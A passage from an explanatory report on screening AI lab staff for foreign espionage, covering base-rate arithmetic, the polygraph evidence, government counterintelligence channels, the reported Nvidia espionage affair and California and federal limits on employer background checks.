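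The foreign-ties screen flags four of the five agents, but it also flags nearly a third of the staff. Passing it offers some reassurance, because it lowers the chance that someone is an agent from one in 1,000 to about one in 3,500. Passing the records screen lowers that chance only to about one in 1,080.

The intelligence lead does well because of the assumption that it is 600 times as likely to flag an agent as an innocent colleague. If leads flagged 0.5 percent of innocent staff, ten times the assumed rate, only about 6 percent of the people flagged would be agents.

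The 3 percent assumed for records is at least the right order of magnitude. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a guide on a job site for people with security clearances, reports that the US government's continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people in one quarter of fiscal 2026. In a workforce of 5,000, that would be more than 50 alerts a quarter, presumably almost all unrelated to spying.

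If the two broad screens err independently, the people flagged by both would include 0.4 agents and about 45 innocent people, so fewer than 1 percent of them would be agents. Pollanen shows that adding more indicators can also mislead. Suppose an employer checks 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. Even this strict-looking rule would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. At a lab of 5,000 it would flag only about one innocent person, so it might be useful there if real agents matched 15 or more indicators, but nobody has shown that they do.

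Some innocent employees would also be flagged more often than others. In another of Pollanen's examples, the system flags anyone who matches three of 100 indicators. It flags 1.4 percent of innocent people in a lightly watched neighbourhood and 32 percent in one where each match is four times as likely. Employees with relatives abroad would be in much the same position as people in the second neighbourhood if the indicators included overseas calls, travel and bank transfers.

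### More agents, or fewer

The least certain number in the example is the five agents. This table keeps the assumed flag rates and changes only that number.

| Agents among 5,000 staff | Records flags that are right | Foreign-ties flags that are right | Leads that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.05% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 38% |
| 50 | 3% | 3% | 86% |
| 500 | 27% | 23% | 99% |

In every row of the table, most of the people the broad screens flag are innocent. A records flag would be more likely right than wrong only if the lab had more than 1,150 agents, nearly a quarter of its staff. For a lead, nine agents would be enough. But the 38 percent figure depends heavily on the number of agents. At a lab with only one, about nine in ten of the people a lead covered would be innocent. Leads also miss 70 percent of agents, however many there are.

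The best public count of spies suggests that five spies among 5,000 employees is a high estimate. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) counts 1,485 people identified as having spied on US soil for a state or a business between 1990 and 2019. In a later article on China, Nowrasteh estimated that a China-born person had about a one in 404,000 chance of committing espionage each year. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 employees, all born in China, would have one identified spy roughly every 80 years.

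The real rate at AI labs must be higher, since the count leaves out unidentified spies and the average resident has nothing that a foreign state wants. For this imaginary lab to have five spies at any moment, each staying for five years, its rate would have to be about 80 times the identified rate. That is possible at a company with secrets this valuable, but it is not a cautious assumption. If there were fewer spies, the broad screens would flag more innocent employees for each one.

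### The polygraph study

The US government faced this problem when it screened staff at the Energy Department's laboratories with the polygraph, which records responses such as heart rate during questioning. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for this screening, drawing on 57 studies. Nearly all were of poor quality, and all were about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, though four loosely simulated screening. The report concluded that the polygraph does better than chance at telling whether someone is lying about a particular event, but is almost certainly less accurate when examiners ask general questions about spying.

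The committee then imagined a test better than any real polygraph and applied it to 10,000 employees, including ten spies, the same base rate as in the example above.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocents who fail | Innocents who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Friendly, to spare innocent staff | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

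At the suspicious setting, about one in 200 people who fail the test is a spy. At the friendly setting, about one in 20 is, and the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but it misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone would be correct for 99.9 percent of employees, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a screen for something this rare.

Choosing more carefully whom to test would help more than improving the polygraph. National Academies Press' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the study, gives the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty person flagged. If one person in 1,000 is a spy and the test is set to catch 80 percent of spies, a poor test flags 741 innocent people for each spy it catches, and a very good one flags 208. If one person in ten is a spy, the same very good test flags about two. A polygraph can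 therefore be useful with a handful of criminal suspects but nearly useless with a whole workforce. An intelligence lead similarly gives investigators a short list of people on whom even a mediocre test may be worth running.

These figures come from a simple statistical model, not from measurements of criminal or credit checks. But the committee said its conclusions would hold for any screen of similar accuracy. The assumed records screen is weaker than the imaginary polygraph, which at its suspicious setting flags spies at five times the rate it flags innocent people. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed later work on a common type of polygraph test and found that research quality had changed little and that the 2003 conclusions still stood.

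The National Research Council's committee worried as much about people passing polygraphs as about people failing them. It found that counterintelligence officials widely believed that someone who passed was "cleared". Robert Hanssen spied on the FBI from inside for 15 years. The committee judged that if he had taken three tests of the kind the FBI was using by 2002, he would probably have passed them for long enough to do considerable damage. Managers who believe that a pass clears someone may relax the other precautions that could catch a spy.

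### When the state knows the screen

The calculations so far use a fixed detection rate, but a foreign state can lower it. The nuclear and banking rules are public, and an intelligence service can check its candidate's records before sending the person to apply. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that runs continuous vetting, said in January 2026 that foreign intelligence services were already exploiting routine hiring to target US defence contractors.

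If such preparation cut the records screen's detection rate from 10 percent to 3 percent, the screen would flag agents and innocent people at the same rate, so a flag would not be evidence of spying. If the detection rate fell to 1 percent, a flagged employee would be less likely to be an agent than an unflagged one.

Critics of the American system for choosing which airline passengers to search thoroughly argued that terrorists could send members on harmless trial flights, see who wasn't selected, and use those people in the attack. A state could similarly have several people apply to a lab and work with whoever was hired.

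Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, found that testing the system can also reduce an attacker's chance of success. In their example, ordinary screening has a 20 percent chance of stopping a lone terrorist, and a thorough search has an 85 percent chance. The system picks him for the thorough search 60 percent of the time, and he will attack only if he has at least a 25 percent chance of success. If he attacks without a trial flight, he succeeds 41 percent of the time. If he takes a trial flight first, the system has a 60 percent chance of picking him, in which case he gives up. If it doesn't pick him, he attacks with an 80 percent chance of success, so his overall chance falls to 32 percent.

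The result depends on there being only one terrorist. If the group had two members whom the system judged independently, it could use whichever one got through, and the same figures would give it a 51 percent chance. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that terrorist groups have an endless supply of unconnected members. A state may not have many recruits who could pass an interview at an AI lab either. But it has less to lose from a failed attempt, since a rejected applicant can usually go home. A modest chance of failure is therefore unlikely to deter it.

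Adaptation matters less for people whom no state chose. A volunteer like Elliot Doxer, who offered Akamai's information to Israel, had not prepared his records for spying before Akamai hired him. Adaptation doesn't change the screen's chance of flagging such a person, though that chance may already be low.

### Spies who never apply

Counting the spies a screen catches leaves out anyone it deterred. The National Research Council thought the polygraph probably deterred some people and led others to confess, but noted that these effects depend on what people believe about the machine. It found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is real. It also found surprisingly little research on deterrence, so nobody can say how many spies a screen keeps away.

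Record checks probably also deter spying by shrinking the pool of possible recruits. A person with a fraud conviction may not bother applying, and a foreign service may not bother approaching them. As an illustration, suppose an intelligence service must sound out 20 engineers to find one who is willing to apply for a job at a lab and spy there, and a quarter of the willing ones have something in their records that would rule them out. The service must then approach about 27 engineers for each usable recruit, and each extra approach increases the risk that someone will report it to the FBI.

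The benefit would not show up in a count of flagged employees, but it could be worth more than catching half an agent, which is what the records screen achieves on average. It applies only to people who have not yet been hired.

Screening can also deter innocent people. The council warned that security agencies might lose staff with scarce skills who feared a false result, and counted that loss as a harm to national security in itself. An AI lab would have the same problem if its screening drove away good security engineers.

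### A closer look or a dismissal

A one-in-300 chance that someone is a spy doesn't justify dismissing them, but it may justify questioning them. If the imaginary lab dismissed everyone its records screen flagged, it would lose about 150 innocent people and, on average, still employ four or five of its five spies. Talking to each flagged person for an hour would take about 150 hours. The foreign-ties screen is harder to follow up, because spending ten hours on each of 1,500 people would occupy eight investigators for a year.

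A mammogram is a weak test, so doctors follow a suspicious result with a biopsy before treating the patient. The National Research Council recommended that agencies, if they used the polygraph at all, treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate in detail. It added that polygraph screening lacks the much better second test that medicine usually has. As the council's committee understood it, the Energy Department's further inquiries almost always cleared employees unless they had confessed.

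Martonosi and Barnett make a related point about airports, where picking the right passengers to search helps only if the search finds the weapon. In their example, making the system ten percentage points better at picking out the terrorist cuts his chance of success from 41 percent to 34.5 percent. Making the searches of both picked and unpicked passengers ten points better cuts it to 31 percent, partly because the system may fail to pick him. Limits on copying model weights likewise apply to everyone at a lab.

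Labs at least have facts to check in a second look, such as the login and badge records that would have exposed Linwei Ding.

A closer look can still penalise an employee if nobody finishes it. The council described a period when the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which led to the "practical suspension" of the officers, sometimes for years. Continuous vetting has had a milder effect. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the defence contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving into new positions, ExecutiveGov reported. A lab that wants its flags to lead only to a closer look should therefore set a deadline for finishing it.

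## What can government counterintelligence see that an employer cannot?

An employer can watch only the employee's side of a recruitment. Counterintelligence agencies can also watch the foreign officer who makes the approach and trace the money that follows, but they often cannot or will not tell the company what they learn. In the Nvidia affair, American officials reportedly spent well over a year watching a businesswoman close to the chief executive, and nobody officially warned him.

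### The government's sources

Intercepted communications can reveal a recruitment at its earliest stage. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets the FBI tap someone inside the United States if a special court finds probable cause that they are an agent of a foreign power. For a citizen or green card holder, the court must generally also find that their activities may involve a crime. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. Executive Order 12333 governs most other interception overseas.

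U.S. intelligence might intercept a call in which an intelligence officer in Shanghai discusses a lab engineer by name, before the engineer has copied any files. A lab can monitor its own systems, but the federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to tap other people's private calls. The government can miss recruitment too, because it cannot legally use Section 702 to target an American, and two people talking in a restaurant may leave nothing to intercept.

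Sources inside foreign intelligence services can supply facts that are available nowhere else, such as the MSS's registration of Ji Chaoqun as an agent. The National Security Act of 1947 and Executive Order 12333 authorise the CIA to recruit such people abroad. The FBI identified Robert Hanssen as a spy in its own ranks after paying a Russian source about $7 million for a file from Moscow. A company that tried to buy a list of agents from an MSS officer would put its staff in China at risk of arrest and might break American law on bribing foreign officials. Even the CIA has few such sources and can lose them. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012.

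The government collects visa and border records mainly under the Immigration and Nationality Act and laws that require airlines to send passenger lists to customs officers. A visa application lists past jobs, education and travel, so it might contradict an engineer's CV. Border records could show repeated short trips that the engineer never mentioned at work. The immigration act makes visa records confidential, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what agencies may disclose about citizens and green card holders. American-born staff have no visa file. A passenger list covers only the flight into or out of the United States, so it would have missed Ana Montes's onward journey from Madrid to Cuba.

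The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to report suspicious transactions and cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Such a report could draw attention to transfers like those Ahmad Abouammo made from Lebanon to his American account. Federal law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a suspicious-activity report, so an employer cannot get one by asking. The government also has trouble using suspicious-activity reports, because banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million in fiscal 2023 and one about a single engineer may go unread. A payment that stays in a foreign bank may produce no American report.

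### The clearance questionnaire

People who need a security clearance fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. Executive orders on access to classified information authorize the form, and it covers foreign ties, which the nuclear industry's published rules leave out.

Applicants must list their foreign relatives. They must also name any foreign national they have had close or continuing contact with in the past seven years and are bound to by affection, influence, common interests or obligation. They also report foreign travel, property, business interests and contacts with foreign officials, except for routine matters such as visa applications. A deliberate lie is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Investigators interview people who know the applicant and compare the answers with government records.

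A lab could ask its staff many of the same questions, but it could not threaten them with prosecution for lying or check their answers against intelligence files. The Privacy Act also prevents it from simply requesting a copy of an employee's clearance form. Often no such form exists, because the government grants clearances only for work that needs them and, with rare exceptions, only to citizens.

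The form also relies on applicants to answer truthfully. When Ji applied to join the Army, he denied having had any contact with a foreign government in the previous seven years. China may already have read many people's answers. In a breach the government disclosed in 2015, hackers whom US officials linked to China stole background-investigation records covering 21.5 million people. A recruiter with those files would know which applicants had declared debts or relatives abroad.

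### Allies and other investigations

Allied intelligence services can tell the US government about the years an employee spent abroad. The United States exchanges intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand under arrangements that date from 1946, and with other countries case by case. Martin and Heijmans report that in 2022 Britain's MI5 was running seven times as many China-related investigations as four years earlier. MI5's files might well include a researcher who worked in London before moving to California. The FBI normally needs the supplying service's permission before it passes a report to a company. Executive Order 12333 also forbids American agencies to ask an ally to do spying that the order bars them from doing themselves.

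The FBI can obtain records through grand jury subpoenas, search warrants and national security letters, which demand certain phone, internet and financial records without a judge's approval. It can then use those records to connect one case with another. A lab might not recognise a number in an engineer's phone, but an FBI agent might know that an officer of China's Ministry of State Security used it to contact someone else. Grand jury secrecy and the Privacy Act keep most of these files from employers.

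But the FBI can connect only information that someone has collected, and there are limits on what it is allowed to collect. Its guidelines allow a limited inquiry, called an assessment, without specific grounds for suspicion. During an assessment, agents can use public information, government records and interviews, but not a wiretap. They are not allowed to investigate someone solely because of their ethnicity or lawful political activity.

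Records held in China are hard for anyone in the United States to obtain. A 2018 Chinese law forbids people and institutions there from giving evidence to foreign criminal investigators without official approval. Google could not see Linwei Ding's salary from a Beijing start-up, and the FBI would have had nearly as much difficulty seeing it unless a spy agency had obtained the payroll by other means.

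### Who knew what at Nvidia

Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen and no relation of Jensen Huang, was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia's chips. American officials suspected her of helping China get around export limits on those chips. Esposito (2026), in *Trump’s Billionaire Pal Targeted in Mystery Woman Spy Plot*, relays a New York Times account that surveillance of her began under the Biden administration. According to an extract in Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026), the surveillance led officials to conclude that she was sending information to Beijing and to discover her close relationship with Jensen Huang.

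An inquiry into chip smuggling turned up a possible spy in contact with the head of Nvidia, the world's most valuable company. She never worked for Nvidia, so the company could see only Megaspeed's orders and some of the meetings, not anything she may have told people in China.

The table draws on those two accounts and on Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026), which brings together reporting from several news organisations.

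| When | What reportedly happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The two met | Both of them |
| June 2024 | They drank whisky together at a bar; two weeks later Megaspeed began buying chips from Nvidia | Anyone who saw the photographs on LinkedIn; Nvidia, for the orders |
| Second half of 2024 | Their affair began | The couple |
| Before late January 2025 | US surveillance of Alice Huang began | US officials |
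| Spring 2025 or earlier | She was in contact with an MSS officer | US intelligence, though when it learned of this is not public |
| June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its do-not-sell list | Nvidia |
| Autumn 2025 | Officials briefed President Trump on the intelligence | The White House |
| 29 October 2026 | The Times published the intelligence findings | The public |
| 6 November 2026 | The Financial Times revealed the affair | The public |

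According to the Times, nobody officially warned Jensen Huang. He gave the same account under questioning on 3 December. *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports his claim that officials never told him the woman in the affair might have ties to Chinese intelligence. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but no official has publicly contradicted him.

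In ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026), an Nvidia spokesperson said the company was confident that the government "would let us know" if it thought someone was a threat to American industry. The company added that it often received government updates about "parties and entities of concern".

Nvidia had discussed Megaspeed with the government by October 2025, according to Raw Story's *Jarring catch in Todd Blanche's China spy pledge* (2026). As far as anyone has shown, those talks were about where the chips were going, not about Alice Huang's contacts with the MSS. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to be careful with her company before it had any known reason to worry that she was a spy. The do-not-sell list did not work well even for its own purpose, because Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of advanced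 Nvidia chips for months.

The government kept quiet, and so did Jensen Huang, who said he had never reported the affair. PBS News' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced an inquiry only after he acknowledged the affair to the board in November 2026. The spy agencies therefore had suspicions about Alice Huang that he apparently did not, and he knew things about the relationship that Nvidia did not. He told senators that he had left his electronic devices with her, but denied giving her sensitive data. A brief private warning might have been enough to make him stop.

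Secrecy rules do not fully explain why no warning came. The Times reported that Trump chose not to act on the briefing and was wary of disrupting Nvidia's chip sales or complicating trade with China. ABC News notes that he owns Nvidia shares, though nobody has shown that this influenced him. If the Times is right, the one person who could have ordered a warning regardless of what the agencies preferred was briefed and chose not to act.

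### What remains allegation

No court or prosecutor has established that Alice Huang spied for China. The Times relied on anonymous people whom officials had briefed on classified surveillance. Inquisitr reports that in November intelligence officials told congressional staff about her contact with the MSS officer, but said they had no evidence that the MSS had told her to begin the affair.

Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not decided whether Alice Huang was a spy, according to Reuters' *US Justice Department has not concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy* (2026). On 5 December, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said his agency had identified national security concerns about her and passed the case to domestic law enforcement. The next day, Blanche said, "I don't even know that she is a spy."

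The FBI is reportedly examining whether she acted as an unregistered foreign agent, in an inquiry separate from the one into chip exports. Prosecutors have not charged her. China calls the allegations baseless. Singapore barred her for misrepresenting her role at Megaspeed but did not investigate her for espionage.

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair*, 2026), and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Blanche says prosecutors have no evidence to charge him or anyone else at Nvidia. Raw Story, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that this assessment rested on Nvidia's months of cooperation with investigations into suspected chip smuggling by two customers. Whether he told Alice Huang anything valuable is a separate question. He denies it, and Nvidia's board found no reason to think that secrets got out. He conceded that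 smugglers had taken advanced Nvidia chips to China, his first such acknowledgement according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

The officials may disagree about Alice Huang, or they may be applying different standards. An analyst can judge that someone is probably an intelligence asset from intercepts that a prosecutor could never show a jury. "Asset" can also mean either a paid agent or a businesswoman who answers an officer's questions to stay on good terms. A company that received the tip in 2025 would have had to act on a judgement that the attorney general still does not accept. Real leads may therefore be less reliable than assumed in the earlier arithmetic.

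### Why warnings don't reach companies

Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, requires American intelligence agencies to warn a person if they learn that someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap that person. The requirement doesn't cover espionage, so an agency that discovers a spy's interest in an AI lab has much more freedom to keep the discovery to itself.

The agency will worry about exposing its source. Suppose only three people in Shanghai knew that an engineer had agreed to help the MSS, and the lab suspends the engineer a week later. The MSS then has a short list of people who might have talked, and one of them could go to prison or worse. Even without a suspension, a sudden change in what the engineer can open might alert the MSS.

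Investigators may also want the employer to leave a suspect alone. The FBI's operation against Xu Yanjun worked because he kept believing that the GE engineer was writing to him. Ali Alzabarah left the country the morning after Twitter confronted him. But waiting also carries risk, much of it for the company. American surveillance of Alice Huang was still running in October 2026, the Times reported, and companies that had been affiliated with her had kept buying Nvidia chips that year. At a lab, an engineer could copy more files during an extra month of surveillance.

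Privacy law is a bigger obstacle when the suspect is American. The Privacy Act generally bars agencies from disclosing a citizen's or green card holder's records without consent, with exceptions that include certain uses the agency has announced in advance. Intelligence reports also normally replace an American's name with a phrase such as "US person". These rules would have done little to protect Alice Huang, a foreigner living abroad, but they would do much more to protect many of a lab's engineers. They are there for a good reason, since someone named in a mistaken tip could lose their job without learning why or getting a chance to answer.

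An agency can share classified information only with someone at the company who has a clearance and a need to know. Labs have been hiring former intelligence officers, who will understand a warning better than most, but people generally lose their access when they leave government. The agency can clear someone for a single briefing or, more easily, write an unclassified version, though that version tends to leave out the useful part. For example, an official can far more readily advise caution about a customer than explain that one of the customer's executives is in touch with the MSS.

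Agencies may also lack the staff to visit and warn companies at risk. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in 2022 that the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case related to China about every 12 hours. In October 2025, Senator Mark Warner released figures suggesting that nearly a quarter of FBI agents were working on immigration enforcement. Companies can be short of staff too. Inquisitr quotes Warner's complaint that Nvidia, with 42,000 employees, had only 26 people working on compliance.

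### The channels that exist

The FBI usually gives specific warnings through defensive briefings. Agents tell a person or organisation that a foreign service may be targeting them and what to look out for, without having to explain how they know.

Axios reported in 2020 that the FBI had briefed Eric Swalwell, then a young congressman, on Christine Fang in about 2015. Fang was a suspected Chinese intelligence operative who had helped raise money for his campaign. He cut off contact with her, and officials did not accuse him of wrongdoing. Fang left the United States in the middle of that year. It is unclear whether the briefing contributed to her departure, but investigators risk losing a suspect whenever they warn a target. Even so, the case suggests that agents could have told Jensen Huang something useful in 2025 without revealing the intercepts.

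Companies sometimes receive specific warnings too, as Twitter did about Alzabarah, but most contact is more general. FBI field offices have staff who deal with local businesses, and the bureau circulates advice about threats through two membership networks, InfraGard for individuals who work in critical industries and the Domestic Security Alliance Council for large companies. In October 2023 the heads of the FBI and its British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts appeared together at Stanford University to warn technology companies about Chinese theft of their research. Such advice might have helped Twitter's unprepared media team, but it doesn't help a lab identify which of its 5,000 employees is meeting an intelligence officer.

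The Army, Navy and Air Force also have investigators who look for spies around their contractors, and firms with clearances must report suspicious approaches to DCSA, the Pentagon's vetting agency. Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives say the assistance is often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*).

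The executives' complaint is easy to believe, given the rules on disclosure. A company that reports a suspicious approach may hand over names, messages and network logs, but the investigator may not be free to confirm even that the recruiter is a known intelligence officer.

The investigators could still be right that they are helping, since one company's report may let them catch the same recruiter at another firm. The first company would probably never hear about it. A lab can't easily tell whether investigators are using its report or have ignored it, and a security team that never hears back has less reason to send another.

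## What can an AI lab lawfully check on its own?

A lab in California can lawfully look into its employees' foreign ties, and in more depth than the nuclear industry's published rules require. It can ask about relatives, travel and outside income, search public sources, and repeat these checks a year later. State law mainly controls how much the lab must tell people when it pays an outside firm to investigate them. Federal law sets firmer limits. It almost always bars a lab from using a polygraph and, with narrow exceptions, from rejecting people because of where they come from.

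### Reports from outside firms

Most employers buy background checks from specialist companies, and the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs those purchases. The act covers reports on criminal history, past jobs and character as well as credit. The employer must tell the person that it may order a report, in a document that contains nothing else, and must get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must send them a copy and a summary of their rights. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide to California's employment rules, describes a 2019 case in which the Ninth Circuit faulted an employer's form partly because it also included state disclosures.

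California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) sets stricter rules when an outside agency reports on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. The employer must name the agency, describe the nature and scope of the investigation and obtain written consent, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. If the person ticks a box asking for a copy of the report, the employer must send one within three business days of receiving it. An employer that rejects someone because of the report must tell them so and explain that they can dispute it, according to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*. Breaking these rules can cost an employer $10,000 per person, or the person's actual losses if greater.

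The consent and copying rules don't apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing. If a lab noticed an engineer uploading source code to a personal account, it could hire an outside firm to investigate without warning the engineer. Federal law has a similar exception.

### Credit reports and criminal records

California bars employers from using credit reports except for certain kinds of job. FindLaw's list of exceptions includes managers and people with access to trade secrets, so it would cover most of a lab's researchers and engineers, but probably not its cleaners or guards. Those lower-paid workers are the ones whose credit files are most likely to reveal financial distress, so the law mainly allows credit checks on the staff for whom they are least useful.

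California also limits how far back a background check agency can look. *Civil Code section 1786.18*, as published by Public.Law, bars reports from including convictions more than seven years old or arrests that did not lead to a conviction. Seyfarth Shaw notes that federal law sets no time limit on convictions for jobs paying $75,000 or more, but California's limit applies at any salary. Nuclear plants, by contrast, evaluate a person's whole criminal record. California makes an exception for employers whom a regulator explicitly requires to look further back, but no regulator requires this of AI labs. Under the state's Fair Chance Act, a lab also cannot ask about convictions until it has made a conditional job offer.

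These limits probably don't make spies much harder for a lab to catch, since most known spies would have passed a full criminal check anyway. They matter more for ordinary theft and fraud.

### Polygraphs and psychological tests

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest that an applicant or employee take a lie detector test. But an employer investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, may ask an employee to take a polygraph if it reasonably suspects them and they had access to the property. The employer can't dismiss them on the result alone.

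The act therefore prohibits mass screening, which the National Research Council found nearly useless, but allows employers to test a few suspects, which the council thought might help. Federal agencies are exempt and can also test some contractors' staff for counterintelligence purposes.

A lab could not simply copy the nuclear industry's psychological assessment either. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars medical examinations before a job offer, and a test designed to find mental illness counts as one. After an offer, the lab could use such a test if everyone entering the same kind of job had to take it.

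### Would a spy learn too much from the report?

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) argued that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. He said a technology company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme affiliated with China's military. ICRAA lets the employee see what the investigator found, and in Lyons's view "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He wants Congress to override the state law and expressly authorise companies to run these checks.

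His worry is reasonable. A spy who reads the report learns which connections the lab found and which it missed, and the spy's service can use that to prepare the next applicant.

But ICRAA is a smaller obstacle than Lyons suggests. The duty to share a report applies to reports from outside agencies, and a lab's own staff can search patents, research papers and Chinese websites without ordering one. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.53*, an employer that looks up public records itself must generally give the person a copy within seven days, unless they have waived that right. The section defines public records as those documenting arrests, indictments, convictions, civil court actions, tax liens and unpaid judgments, which excludes a Chinese start-up programme's announcement of its latest founders. The suspicion exception also covers many of the cases where secrecy matters most.

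The law is a bigger problem for a small company that must hire an outside firm than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which have dozens of counterintelligence staff.

There is also a good case for telling people what an investigator has found. The legislative findings that now open the law cite the need for fairness and respect for privacy, and the rapid growth of identity theft, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786*. Foreign-influence research is especially prone to mistaken identity. Many Chinese names look identical when written in the Latin alphabet, so an analyst could easily attribute a namesake's post at a military university to an applicant. An applicant who saw the report would spot the error at once.

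Another rule, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars agencies from passing on a damaging claim from an interview unless they have tried to confirm it with someone who has direct knowledge, or the person interviewed was the best possible source. This makes it harder for a jealous former colleague to ruin someone's chances with a rumour.

Just Security proposes a narrower change than Lyons does. Congress would override ICRAA's procedures only for defined sensitive jobs at AI companies and leave the other protections in place. Without a new law, a lab could still partly address both concerns by telling the applicant which facts worry it while keeping its own analysis private.

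### National origin and citizenship

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin, which includes ancestry, so a lab may not reject someone because they or their parents were born in China. The act makes an exception for jobs covered by a federal national security programme, so a lab can turn away someone who cannot get the clearance that a job requires. The requirement has to come from the government, so the lab's own security policy would not qualify.

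The Supreme Court held in 1973 that Title VII does not stop employers from preferring citizens unless the preference has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. But since 1986, the Immigration and Nationality Act has forbidden employers to favour citizens over refugees, people granted asylum and many green card holders. The Act does not protect people on temporary work visas in the same way, and it allows citizenship requirements imposed by a law, regulation, executive order or government contract.

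Under federal law alone, a lab might be able to refuse to hire anyone on a temporary visa. It could not safely refuse only Chinese visa holders, because a court would probably treat that as national-origin discrimination. California also restricts discrimination by immigration status, so refusing all temporary visa holders would be risky there.

Export controls are the main reason a lab might have to treat staff differently by nationality. The United States treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country. According to Just Security, Chinese nationals often need a licence where nationals of partner countries do not. The government's policy is to refuse Chinese nationals licences for military technical data. A lab might therefore have to keep them out of tests designed to make a model produce weapons information.

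Employers can apply these rules too broadly, because green card holders, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign persons under them. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-compliance procedures had discriminated against some people in these groups.

### What a foreign-influence check can include

Searching public sources is the least intrusive addition to record checks. An analyst can compare an applicant's CV with papers, patents, company registers and lists of scholarship winners in the applicant's own language. Someone who knew Russian technology companies might have recognised NeoBIT on Alexey Karetnikov's Facebook page. MiraclePlus published a summary of Linwei Ding's business more than a month before a stranger alerted Google, so a search for his name in December 2023 could have found it.

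Searches of public sources won't find private conversations, and California forbids employers from demanding access to personal social media accounts except in certain investigations. China has also made some corporate databases harder to use from abroad.

Labs can also ask people directly about their foreign ties. Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, suggest borrowing from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control American military technology. Under that section, nationality alone does not bar someone from access, and companies screen for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. The rule was written for foreign companies that handle American defence goods, so a lab would be adopting its questions voluntarily.

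The rule would cause two problems at an AI lab. It presumes that an employee with substantive contacts in a listed country poses a risk, which could include a researcher who phones her mother in Shanghai every week. Saudi Arabia is also not on the list, so a lab that copied the rule exactly would have learned nothing about the Saudi royal who was messaging Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder.

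For the most sensitive jobs, Khawam and Schnabel recommend adapting SEAD-4, the 2017 directive that contains the government's 13 guidelines for granting clearances, including those on foreign influence, foreign preference and finances. Under the foreign influence guideline, an official asks whether a foreign tie could realistically put the person under pressure. If the tie is to a relative, the answer depends on the relative's job and country and on how deep the person's roots in the United States are. This is a better test than counting contacts, but applying it takes experience. A lab would also have to leave out or rewrite the guidelines on mental health and alcohol because of the limits on medical questions.

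These questions don't work well if the person lies, and some honest answers will be wrong. Lyons says that researchers in Chinese talent programmes often don't know that the organisation sponsoring them works for the government. Still, like Twitter's rule on gifts, a duty to declare second jobs and dealings with foreign officials would give a lab grounds to discipline anyone who conceals them, whatever their nationality.

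Repeating the checks is lawful but needs more paperwork in California. According to findings in a 2019 state bill, published by LegiPlex, California's consent rules operate "somewhat differently" from federal law, under which employers commonly rely on one signature for later reports. A cautious lab would ask for a new signature each time it ordered an outside report. That makes continuous vetting through an outside agency awkward, though a lab's own staff could repeat their public research as often as they liked.

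### Who would face which check

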